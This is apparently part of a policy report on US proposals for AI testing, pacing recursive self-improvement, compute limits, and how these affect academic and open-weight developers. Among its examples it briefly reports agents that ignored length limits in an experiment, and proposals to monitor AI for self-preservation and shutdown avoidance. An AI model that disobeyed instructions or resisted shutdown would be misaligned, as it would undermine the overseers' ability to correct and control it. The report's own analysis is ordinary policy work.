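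Figures from inside companies also vary by task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models. An evaluator who tested only training-run checks would reach a very different conclusion from one who tested only this kind of coding.

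Even a perfect score for research ability wouldn't show that self-improvement was about to accelerate. Suppose one improvement makes an AI system a good enough researcher to find r further improvements of the same size, and each of those leads to r more. If r is less than 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

Suppose each gain in capability leads to a further gain r times as large. An r of 0.5 then doubles the original gain and an r of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, but at 1 or above the total grows without limit. A test that could estimate r only to within 0.2 couldn't distinguish the tenfold gain from runaway growth.

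*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this idea more realistic by including the delay before a discovery comes into use and the growing difficulty of finding new ones. The paper concludes that self-amplifying growth begins when a whole research system crosses a stability boundary, which need not happen at any particular level of intelligence. The same downloaded model might therefore push a company with 100,000 chips across the boundary but not a university laboratory with 50. Current tests measure parts of the self-improvement process but don't establish how much a better AI researcher speeds up later development.

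Another problem is that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines the warning signs very broadly. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction" from its designers or operators. That would cover the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which ignored strict limits on the length of their papers. The department is supposed to measure the likelihood of such events, but under that definition nearly every model would eventually have one. The department would need to separate trivial failures from attempts to evade shutdown, which the bill doesn't require.

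### What a false alarm would cost

Suppose evaluators test 50 models, two of which can automate most AI research. The test detects 90% of the models with this ability and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it would flag 1.8 capable models and 4.8 others, so nearly three-quarters of the flags would be false. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 10% to 1% would reduce that share to about a fifth. The share also falls as the ability becomes more common. If 25 of the 50 models had it, one flag in ten would be false with the original test.

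Neither bill would automatically stop a release if testing found early signs of superintelligence. The Energy Department would report its findings to the developer and use them in its yearly advice to Congress, and other bills could set limits based on similar findings. A university's lawyers or a project's donors might delay or stop a release before any law required it. If an open model's usefulness halved every six months, it would lose 29% of its remaining value during a three-month delay.

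If a test suggested that a model could replace a large company's research staff, the company could use its own records to show officials which tasks still needed people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, tracks the company's use of agents, how its researchers divide their time, and how many experiments they run. An open project with 15 researchers may have no such records. Even if it did, they wouldn't show what a much richer laboratory could do with the published weights.

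The project could instead run a trial that compares engineers' work with and without the model. Twenty engineers working 80 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $160,000 before computing costs. A test like the one Kirgis and colleagues ran would need much less money for the model, but it would need unpublished research questions and several days of experts' time. A small group would struggle to do either during a release.

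Open projects have an advantage if the government publishes its testing method, because other laboratories can download the weights, rerun the test and catch a mistake. But a project may need that help before release, when only its developers and the evaluators have the model. A law could require the government to give the developer the test and its results, allow time for a reply, and pay for an independent repeat of the test if the developer couldn't afford one. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give participants a formal report but includes none of these other protections.

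### Money and access for academics

Testing laws could create work that universities are well suited to do. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls for blind evaluations and, where feasible, independent third-party assessments. If the Energy Department hired academics for these, they could be paid to study closed models that companies now show only to selected outsiders. The White House's year-end deadline for hiring safety auditors, which Hashim and colleagues reported, could also create work for universities, though commercial firms are better prepared to take it on at short notice.

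Better measurements would help researchers outside government. Kirgis and colleagues let others check their judgment by releasing their expert reviews and, for the question whose original paper had become public, the agents' logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive company figures in confidence and report them as industry-wide totals. This would let academics see AI's role in company research without exposing any one company's plans. Neither bill requires the government to publish such totals, but Congress could add that requirement in one sentence.

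Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has proposed funding research directly through the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, which he developed in consultation with Nate Soares of MIRI. According to his office, the bill would provide federal grants and a NIST program to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and to prevent these traits. As described, the bill places no burden on open laboratories and could support small academic teams, which most of these bills leave out.

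The amount of testing would depend on the size of the grants. Sherman talks of spending "a few million dollars", which Congress would have to appropriate separately from authorizing the grants. Three million dollars would cover the model use for 1,000 agent runs like those of Kirgis and colleagues, but a university that also had to pay for staff and experiments could afford far fewer. Self-awareness and ambition are even harder to test for than research ability, so the grants would also need to support better measurement before anyone used the results for regulation.

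Sherman also tried to put these traits into a legal definition in a June 2026 amendment to a House bill. U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would extend an existing term to AI that "may possess" one or more "indicator properties" of self-awareness, ambition or shutdown avoidance. One indicator is the capacity to keep and use an internal model of itself over time. A robotics group might build that capacity into a robot so that it could recover from a broken leg. Because the definition covers any AI that "may" have such a property, the group could find it almost impossible to show that its system falls outside it.

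A second proposal for the same bill, also titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), urged the government to work with frontier AI companies to research these traits, but didn't mention universities. Grants open to academics would be a better way to get independent answers, since the companies have a commercial interest in the results.

### Classified tests and public research tools

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires the Energy Department to offer classified testing and describes the independent assessments as classified too. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon could itself help someone build one, and developers could train their models on published questions to get better scores.

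But academics normally have to publish their work and let others check it. Many universities restrict classified research on campus, and most of their foreign students couldn't get a security clearance. An open laboratory might learn that its model had failed a test but not be allowed to tell the model's users why. The department could avoid many of these problems by keeping dangerous questions secret and publishing its scoring methods, error rates and results in broad categories. Tests of whether a model can do ordinary AI research, such as reproducing a published paper, rarely need to be secret.

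Secrecy could increase further if the National Nuclear Security Administration, the nuclear weapons agency, ran the tests. A House bill introduced on 27 July 2026 would have the agency set up an AI evaluation program, according to AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026*.

Some tests could also become too expensive for anyone except large firms. Khan warns that audits and pre-release evaluations can impose an entry cost on startups trying to join the frontier developers. She points out that OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI design its methods with the companies it measures. A test built around those companies' internal systems might require staff-time records and usage logs that an open laboratory never had. Officials could reduce this problem by accepting simpler evidence from small developers and involving universities in test design.

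Academics and hobbyists already publish agent programs that improve other AI programs or themselves. Kirgis and colleagues list the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. It modifies its own code and keeps the versions that score well on programming tests. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes such systems as promising in coding, but says their effect on the efficiency of frontier AI research remains unclear.

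A program like this changes its own functions, so it could show part of what the Hawley–Blumenthal bill means by superintelligence without coming near human ability in most fields. That alone would create no duties. The harder case is an agent program that runs on a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill's definition of an AI system includes a "program, or tool", so an official could argue that the program and the model together form an advanced system that the program's author has substantially modified. The better reading is that the author has written separate software and modified nothing, because the model's weights stay the same.

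A later law could remove that protection. The Energy Department's plan for permanent oversight would have to recommend licensing requirements and outline continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. If the plan treated software for self-improvement as a warning sign in itself, the resulting rules could cover a graduate student who posted a few hundred lines of code. Limiting the rules to tools that evaluators had shown to speed up frontier development would exempt most published research, but it would require causal measurements that researchers don't yet have.

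## Limits on capability growth and on automated AI research

Under the two monitoring bills, companies could keep automating their research regardless of the test results. The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI slow them down by limiting either capability growth or the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues quote wording from the draft that would require a company to "specify ... and adhere to" its limits and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

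A capability limit restricts how much a company's models can improve. For instance, CAISI might let a company's best model improve by no more than five points a quarter on an agreed set of tests. An input limit restricts what the company puts into its research, such as chips, data or AI agents. A company could break a capability limit through a good idea, without buying more chips, or break an input limit by using chips wastefully, without improving its models.

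The word "specify" suggests that each company would propose its own limit for CAISI to accept or reject, although CAISI might also set the limits itself. Leaving the numbers to an agency fits Rep. Sara Jacobs's description of the law, in her office's announcement, as "built to adapt as the technology changes". It also means that an open laboratory couldn't tell from the statute how fast it was allowed to improve its models.

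Oversight is harder to quantify. It could mean that a person approves each training run, reads all the code an AI agent writes, or looks at the results once a week. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 small changes to a training program overnight. A researcher who spent two minutes on each would need 33 hours, so a rule requiring a person to check every change would end this kind of experiment. Approving the plan beforehand and checking the ten best results might take an hour.

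### The Pacing the Frontier statement

The company employees who signed Pacing the Frontier in July 2026 asked for less than this. They wanted tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to use them yet. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support from their official accounts, according to Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank (Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self-improvement*).

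IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* divides the argument behind the statement into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. It finds evidence of rapid progress toward automation, but says much less is understood about how far automation would speed up AI progress or what risks it would bring.

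IFP therefore proposes a conditional rule. The government would specify which automated research activities could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. Universities would probably find this easier to accept than a permanent limit, because most academic experiments would stay far below the thresholds.

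### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needed time to keep up. In November, he turned this into principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), asking for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

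The speed limit depends on where self-improvement becomes dangerous. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently. He calls the other extreme "full RSI", in which models build successors that build their own successors, with no human intervention or understanding. To draw a line between the two, he proposes that a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities should not help improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

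Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable, according to a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

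Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if the wait for each generation delayed the schedule by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is more favorable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the group's forecasting model to estimate how much each measure would delay two milestones.

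| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic is also delaying the main training run of its next model by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, so the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than any single figure. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

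In its experiment, Anthropic promises only that it won't use the new model for this research itself. Amodei's legal proposal could also affect academics, because its wording restricts what the model does, whoever is using it. If a company released a model on day 10 of a 60-day wait and a student used it to speed up a training method that later went into a frontier model, the company might have broken the law. The company could avoid this by keeping the model from all customers until day 60 or by refusing their requests for help with AI research. Congress could spare academics by limiting the wait to a developer's own research.

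OpenAI's leaders published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), they called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to be raised only as safeguards are proven. They proposed no waiting period and gave the government no role in enforcement. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

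### How officials would measure a limit

To enforce a capability limit, an agency needs a score it can compare from month to month. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, along with some private tests that developers can't prepare for.

Suppose a company's best model scores 150 and its next one, three months later, scores 154. The measured growth is about 1.3 points a month. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, which is 0.9 points a month. The agency couldn't say with any confidence whether the company had broken a limit of one point a month.

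A growth limit could also restrict the wrong developer. Under a limit of 12 points a year, an open laboratory whose best model went from 110 to 130 would break the law, while a frontier company that went from 150 to 160 would comply, even though the laboratory would still be 30 points behind. If the purpose is to control the frontier, the law should limit growth only above the level that others have already reached.

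The agency would also have to decide what counts as the model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that a deployed model's abilities depend heavily on its tools, such as coding environments and web search. So outsiders might make a company's model more capable after release by writing a better agent program for it, and the company would need to know whether their work counted against its allowance.

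A limit on inputs doesn't rely on test scores, but it requires close inspection of the company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such a limit might work. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours used, the person responsible and the code or data involved. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify each job as capabilities research or something else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, and an independent auditor would check the report. In the paper's example, capabilities research uses 20% of the company's computing with pacing, compared with 66% without it.

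Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as capability research. Dean and Larsen include anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit that a precise definition is hard to write. For example, a method that stops a model from making false statements makes it both safer and more useful. They estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, but a university computing center with hundreds of unrelated users would find the detailed logging this requires much harder than a company would.

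Lifland and colleagues suggest another way to control inputs, which is to require companies to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside users and 25% for safety work. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work, giving academics a great deal of new material to study. This rule makes sense only for commercial developers, because a university has no customers and could never meet the 70% minimum.

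In September, Amodei suggested limiting computing for capabilities research. He now prefers to block models that reach certain capability levels without the corresponding safety measures. Parekh explains that this rewards companies for making models safer, whereas a computing limit only slows them down. Lifland favors the computing limit. Its advantage is that an auditor can count chip-hours even when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is.

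### Four academic projects

Consider four projects that a university group might run on a few dozen chips:

- An AI coding agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs it, and keeps the changes that help.
- A program searches automatically through thousands of model designs.
- Students reproduce a company's reinforcement-learning method from its published description and release their code.
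- A professor and two students write a paper on an algorithm that trains models with 30% less compute.

A law that applies only to developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers none of these. The group could even let its agent run unsupervised for a month. Such a law would affect the group mainly by restricting the hosted model behind the agent.

If a law regulated an activity regardless of who carried it out, its coverage would depend on how it defined that activity. The table shows what three of the rules above would cover if every reference to frontier models and developers were removed.

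| Project | Waiting period for new models | Ban on fully automated research | Limit on capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent improves a training script | Covered while the agent's model is new | Covered if nobody reviews the changes | Covered |
| Automated search over designs | Covered only if a new AI model proposes the designs | Depends on whether choosing the goal counts as oversight | Covered |
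| Replication of a reinforcement-learning method | Probably not covered | Not covered, because people do the research | Covered |
| Paper on a more efficient algorithm | Not covered if people did the work | Not covered | Experiments covered, but not the writing |

The coding agent comes closest to what the proposals' backers worry about. If the group then used the newly trained model as the agent, it would have a small self-improving system, and a 60-day wait at each of ten rounds would add 600 days to the project. The system might still be far less capable than a model anyone could download.

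Automated AI research dates back to at least 2016, when Google researchers had one neural network propose designs for another and tested 12,800 of them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a call by international scientists for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. Google's automated search would satisfy that rule if starting the program counted as approval, but not if a person had to approve every design.

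Replications are often cheap. In January 2025, a team at Berkeley reproduced part of DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning results on a number puzzle for about $30 of computing. In such an experiment, a model learns from its own attempts. This could count as self-improvement under a careless definition, even though people still choose the method, write the code and decide what to try next.

Only the limit on capabilities research would cover all four projects, but it would also cover much of ordinary machine-learning research. Without a developer threshold, a student would need to know whether a homework assignment counted toward a national allowance. The definitions of covered activities are workable only with such a threshold or a test of whether the work could advance the frontier.

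### The efficiency problem

The efficiency paper seems the most harmless of the four, but it could affect the frontier most. Anyone who reads it can train a better model on the same chips. The effect on a growth limit follows from a simple formula:

E = C × A,

where C is the compute used to train a model, A is how much each operation achieves compared with a starting year, and E is effective compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, A grows about 2.8 times a year. If regulators let E only double in a year, companies would have to cut C by 29%. To keep E constant, they would have to cut it by about 65%.

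Some of the gains come from outside the big companies. In late 2024, Keller Jordan and several collaborators published code and a blog post for Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Moonshot AI found that Muon needed about half as much compute as the standard method, and used a version of it to train Kimi K2.

The effect of a limit on computing also depends on how the law measures it. FlashAttention, published by a Stanford-led team in 2022, makes training faster by moving less data between parts of a chip. It would let a company train more under a limit on chip-hours, such as Dean and Larsen's, but not under a limit on operations, because it does slightly more arithmetic.

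Large companies benefit from published methods at least as much as small ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that big laboratories still follow the academic literature and can copy from groups with less computing power. Heim and Pilz explain in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that cheaper training lets more groups reproduce what AI can already do, but also helps the biggest spenders advance the frontier.

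Each large published improvement would therefore make a strict limit harder to maintain. The government could let capabilities grow faster than planned or cut companies' computing again. It has no such control over foreign developers who read the same paper, so some officials would want to block publication.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that publishing research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques should be illegal. MIRI's November 2025 draft international agreement would restrict such research and prohibit large training runs. In 2024, Gladstone AI, a consultancy commissioned by the State Department, recommended that the government urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Hashim and colleagues' summary of the SAFE AI Act draft mentions no limit on research papers.

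In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against confining powerful AI to a few developers. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already too widespread for that to work, and that such a policy would leave society dependent on a handful of companies. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to restrict open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

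A publication ban would have to identify the important papers in advance, which is very difficult. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper that mainly reported better machine translation. Companies also never publish many of their improvements, and the unpublished share will probably grow as they automate their research. Banning universities from publishing would therefore slow frontier AI only slightly, and it would deprive outside researchers of most of what they know about training. If MIRI is right that even a few more advances could be fatal, a small delay might justify that loss, but only under an agreement that also stopped the companies and other countries.

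### Free speech and secret research

A limit on experiments is the easiest of these rules to defend in an American court. The government already regulates work with pathogens and human subjects, and the Supreme Court has never held that the First Amendment protects a scientific experiment as such. A university could argue that a limit on its experiments also limits what it can publish, but judges would probably still treat a general limit on computing as a rule about conduct, unless its purpose was to keep certain ideas from spreading.

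A rule against publishing a paper would face a much harder test. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. A ban on papers about efficient training would also single out speech by its subject, so the government would normally have to show that it had a compelling reason and that the rule was no broader than necessary.

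The government's best precedent on technical secrets is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produces it. The precedent is weak because the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Training algorithms also have far more peaceful uses than hydrogen bomb designs do.

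Supporters of restrictions could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let Congress ban even training in peaceful dispute resolution for foreign terrorist groups, and gave weight to the government's judgment about national security. But that law applied to help given in coordination with listed groups, which a professor doesn't provide by posting a paper publicly, and the Court said the law left independent speech alone.

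The main cases on computer code came from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein* that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding, and the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

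That protection is limited. Under *Junger*, the government can still regulate what code does when someone runs it, if the rule serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The Second Circuit applied a similar test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A court might accept a narrow rule against code that carries out cyberattacks, but a rule against all code that speeds up training would be much harder to justify.

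Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than papers or source code. Nobody can learn an idea by reading 70 billion numbers the way a programmer can by reading source code, and most people download weights to run them. Open laboratories can reply that they publish weights to report a scientific result and that other researchers study them with software. They can also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. A judge could accept these arguments and still uphold a rule aimed at what the weights do.

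If courts did treat weights as speech, pre-release approval would need strict safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, requires a licensing body to decide quickly and to go to court itself if it wants to stop publication. The Ninth Circuit panel applied those requirements in *Bernstein*. An approval system with no deadline would fail them. A system like the one in Anthropic's October draft would come closer to meeting them because it makes the government go to court.

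The government can't simply classify a private laboratory's paper. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and excludes basic research not clearly related to national security. Classifying other research would probably require a new law like the Atomic Energy Act. Patent law gives the government a narrower power to order that inventions be kept secret. In 1978, it imposed such an order on an encryption device that a University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee professor was trying to patent, then withdrew it after protests. Many cryptographers later agreed to send papers to the National Security Agency for voluntary review before publication.

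Federal money gives officials another way to control publication. Under a 1985 directive from President Reagan, the results of federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, with classification as the means of control where national security requires it. An agency can therefore offer a classified contract, which a university can refuse, but the agency has less freedom to demand a veto over the publication of unclassified work. In 1991, a federal judge struck down a contract term that would have required Stanford to get the government's permission before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart device.

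## Compliance costs and the interests of large laboratories

Following any of these rules costs money. Critics argue that safety rules therefore favor the companies already at the top of the market, because an expense that a large company barely notices can stop a small competitor. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies use their influence to get rules that serve them instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

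### What a covered developer pays for

California's SB 53 already imposes many of the costs that a federal law would. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). It must review the framework every year. Brookings adds that the developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, and give employees a confidential way to raise concerns.

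Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, quotes wages of $42.67 an hour for a compliance officer and $100.61 for a lawyer, which California's economists used for a different set of rules. At those rates, employing one of each full time to handle compliance would cost about $300,000 a year before benefits.

CSIS attributes the current consensus on frontier rules to a "coevolution between governments and companies". The largest laboratories were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to, so they can meet some legal requirements with documents and staff they already have. A newcomer would have to write the documents and hire the staff.

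Audits would be a further expense under the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a large developer could hire any auditor with basic competence to certify that it followed its chosen framework, and only very large developers would need a licensed organization to judge whether their safety practices were good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The next requires more confidential information and an examination of the whole company, and the top two aren't feasible yet. The paper also calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors. Until that happens, small laboratories may have to compete with large companies such as Google for auditors' time.

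Security could cost a closed laboratory more than all of this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the highest security level as protection that could plausibly stop top-priority attacks by the world's most capable cyber powers. Openness reduces this expense, because an open laboratory needs to guard its weights only until it publishes them.

### Published estimates

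A fixed cost F takes up this share of a development budget B:

share = F / B.

If an audit and its paperwork cost $1 million, they would take up 0.1% of a $1 billion budget and half of a $2 million budget. A developer would need a budget of more than $20 million to keep the share below 5%.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs. The nonprofit estimated the cost of meeting the European Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it budgeted €362,500 for five extra staff to spend three months on internal evaluations, about €101,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. Larger models would need longer evaluations but the same documentation and quality management.

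| Training compute | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended stricter rules. But it assumed that every developer buys its own chips and spends €41 million a year on staff, which makes compliance a small share of a large budget. A university usually rents or borrows chips and has a smaller payroll. The Apertus run fell between the last two rows in size and used about $9 million of computing at rental prices, so the same compliance work would have added about a tenth to its computing bill.

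American estimates vary even more. The Commerce Department expected a proposed reporting rule for frontier developers to take 5,000 hours a year in total. If the rule covered 15 companies, the most the department expected, each would spend an average of 333 hours a year, or about $33,500 at a lawyer's wage. Industry groups called the total much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. For a program with a $2 million budget, $33,500 would be under 2% of the budget and $815,500 would be 41%.

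Rinehart suspects that officials underestimate these costs. He asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their first-year estimates for the reporting rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. This is weak evidence because the estimates aren't based on experience with the forms. He also cites better evidence, a 2018 review of other federal paperwork estimates by Congress's auditors. They found that one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

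*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems or add up to 17% to development costs. The 17% figure appears to come from a 2021 study for the European Commission on high-risk applications such as hiring software, so it is a poor guide to the cost of regulating a frontier model.

### When a threshold protects small developers

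Supporters of the bills reply that a $2 million program falls far below the compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million, so $1.5 million in compliance costs would add only 1.5%. That share is also shrinking for the leading laboratories. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a 2026 frontier program and $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027.

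This answer works for most academic projects, but it fails when a developer's budget doesn't reflect the computing behind its model. Suppose a nonprofit trains a frontier model on $140 million of donated computing and has $2 million in cash. A $1 million audit would take half its cash. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't require the audit, because the act's lowest tier requires only transparency and incident reports. The nonprofit could afford those if the Commerce Department's figures are right, but it would struggle if Wan's are.

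The answer also fails if a law treats a student who fine-tunes a frontier model as its developer, or defines frontier models by what they can do. Brundage and colleagues count as frontier any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best. That definition would cover many open-weight models trained with far less than 10²⁶ operations, including cheap distilled ones, and their developers would have much smaller budgets for an audit.

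Customers can still demand an audit certificate from a laboratory that the legal threshold exempts, and a hospital or insurer might do so once large companies can show one.

### How a rule changes the decision to publish

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study a law that gives open models lighter treatment, as the EU AI Act does. The two players are a "generalist", which trains a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which fine-tunes it for a particular use. Before they act, a regulator chooses how open a model must be to escape a penalty.

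The game represents openness as a number from 0, for an unreleased model, to 1, for a model with everything public and no restrictions on use. The players agree how to divide their revenue, the generalist chooses how open to be, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model. Opening the model makes it cheaper to improve but leaves the specialist paying to run it. The generalist gives up revenue but gains reputation. The game includes no rival generalist and no harm to the public.

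For a given revenue split and final performance, the generalist opens the model to the required level when

p > θ × [α₁(δ − ε − c) + α₀].

Here p is the penalty for being too closed and θ is the required openness. The model's performance is α₀ before fine-tuning and α₁ afterward, and revenue equals α₁. The generalist keeps a share δ of that revenue if the model is fully closed and gains a share ε in reputation if it is fully open. Running the model costs c per unit of performance. The last term, α₀, is the cost of preparing a fully open release, which is assumed to be higher for a more capable system.

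With a fairly low openness requirement (θ = 0.2, with δ = 0.8, ε = 0.1, c = 0.05, α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 1.035), the penalty must exceed 0.33, about a third of the two players' revenue, before the generalist opens its model. A smaller penalty costs the generalist money without changing how it releases the model. If both the penalty and the required openness are too high, the generalist may withdraw the model. Qiu and colleagues find that a well-chosen rule can benefit both players when the original model is weak, but mostly transfers value from the generalist to the specialist when the model is strong.

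The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill offer no comparable reward for openness. An audit that costs the same for open and closed models does not affect a developer's choice between them. It can still stop a developer from training the model at all, and an open laboratory with little revenue would probably give up first. A cost that falls only on published weights, such as liability for strangers' modifications, encourages developers to keep weights private, so it threatens open release more than ordinary audit fees do.

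### The open-weights letter

In July 2026, large companies took opposing public positions on open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled the best public models of early 2026. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's Fable, and Moonshot denied the accusation. Officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models.

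On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies asked Washington in a public letter to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. None of the 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The August copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250 companies and organizations. Techdirt (2026) credits Nvidia with organizing the letter, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft.

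The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, prevent dependence on a single supplier, and let more people find and fix security flaws. They conceded that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They also asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, and defended distillation as a normal technique. They opposed bans but didn't discuss audits or the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the day before.

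Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI's signature was a little surprising. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI said it supported open models within a national framework, but hadn't explained how that would work. Signing didn't commit it to much, because a company that opposes "premature" restrictions can still support restrictions later.

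Anthropic did not sign. In a statement on 27 July, the company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models built by startups and academics.

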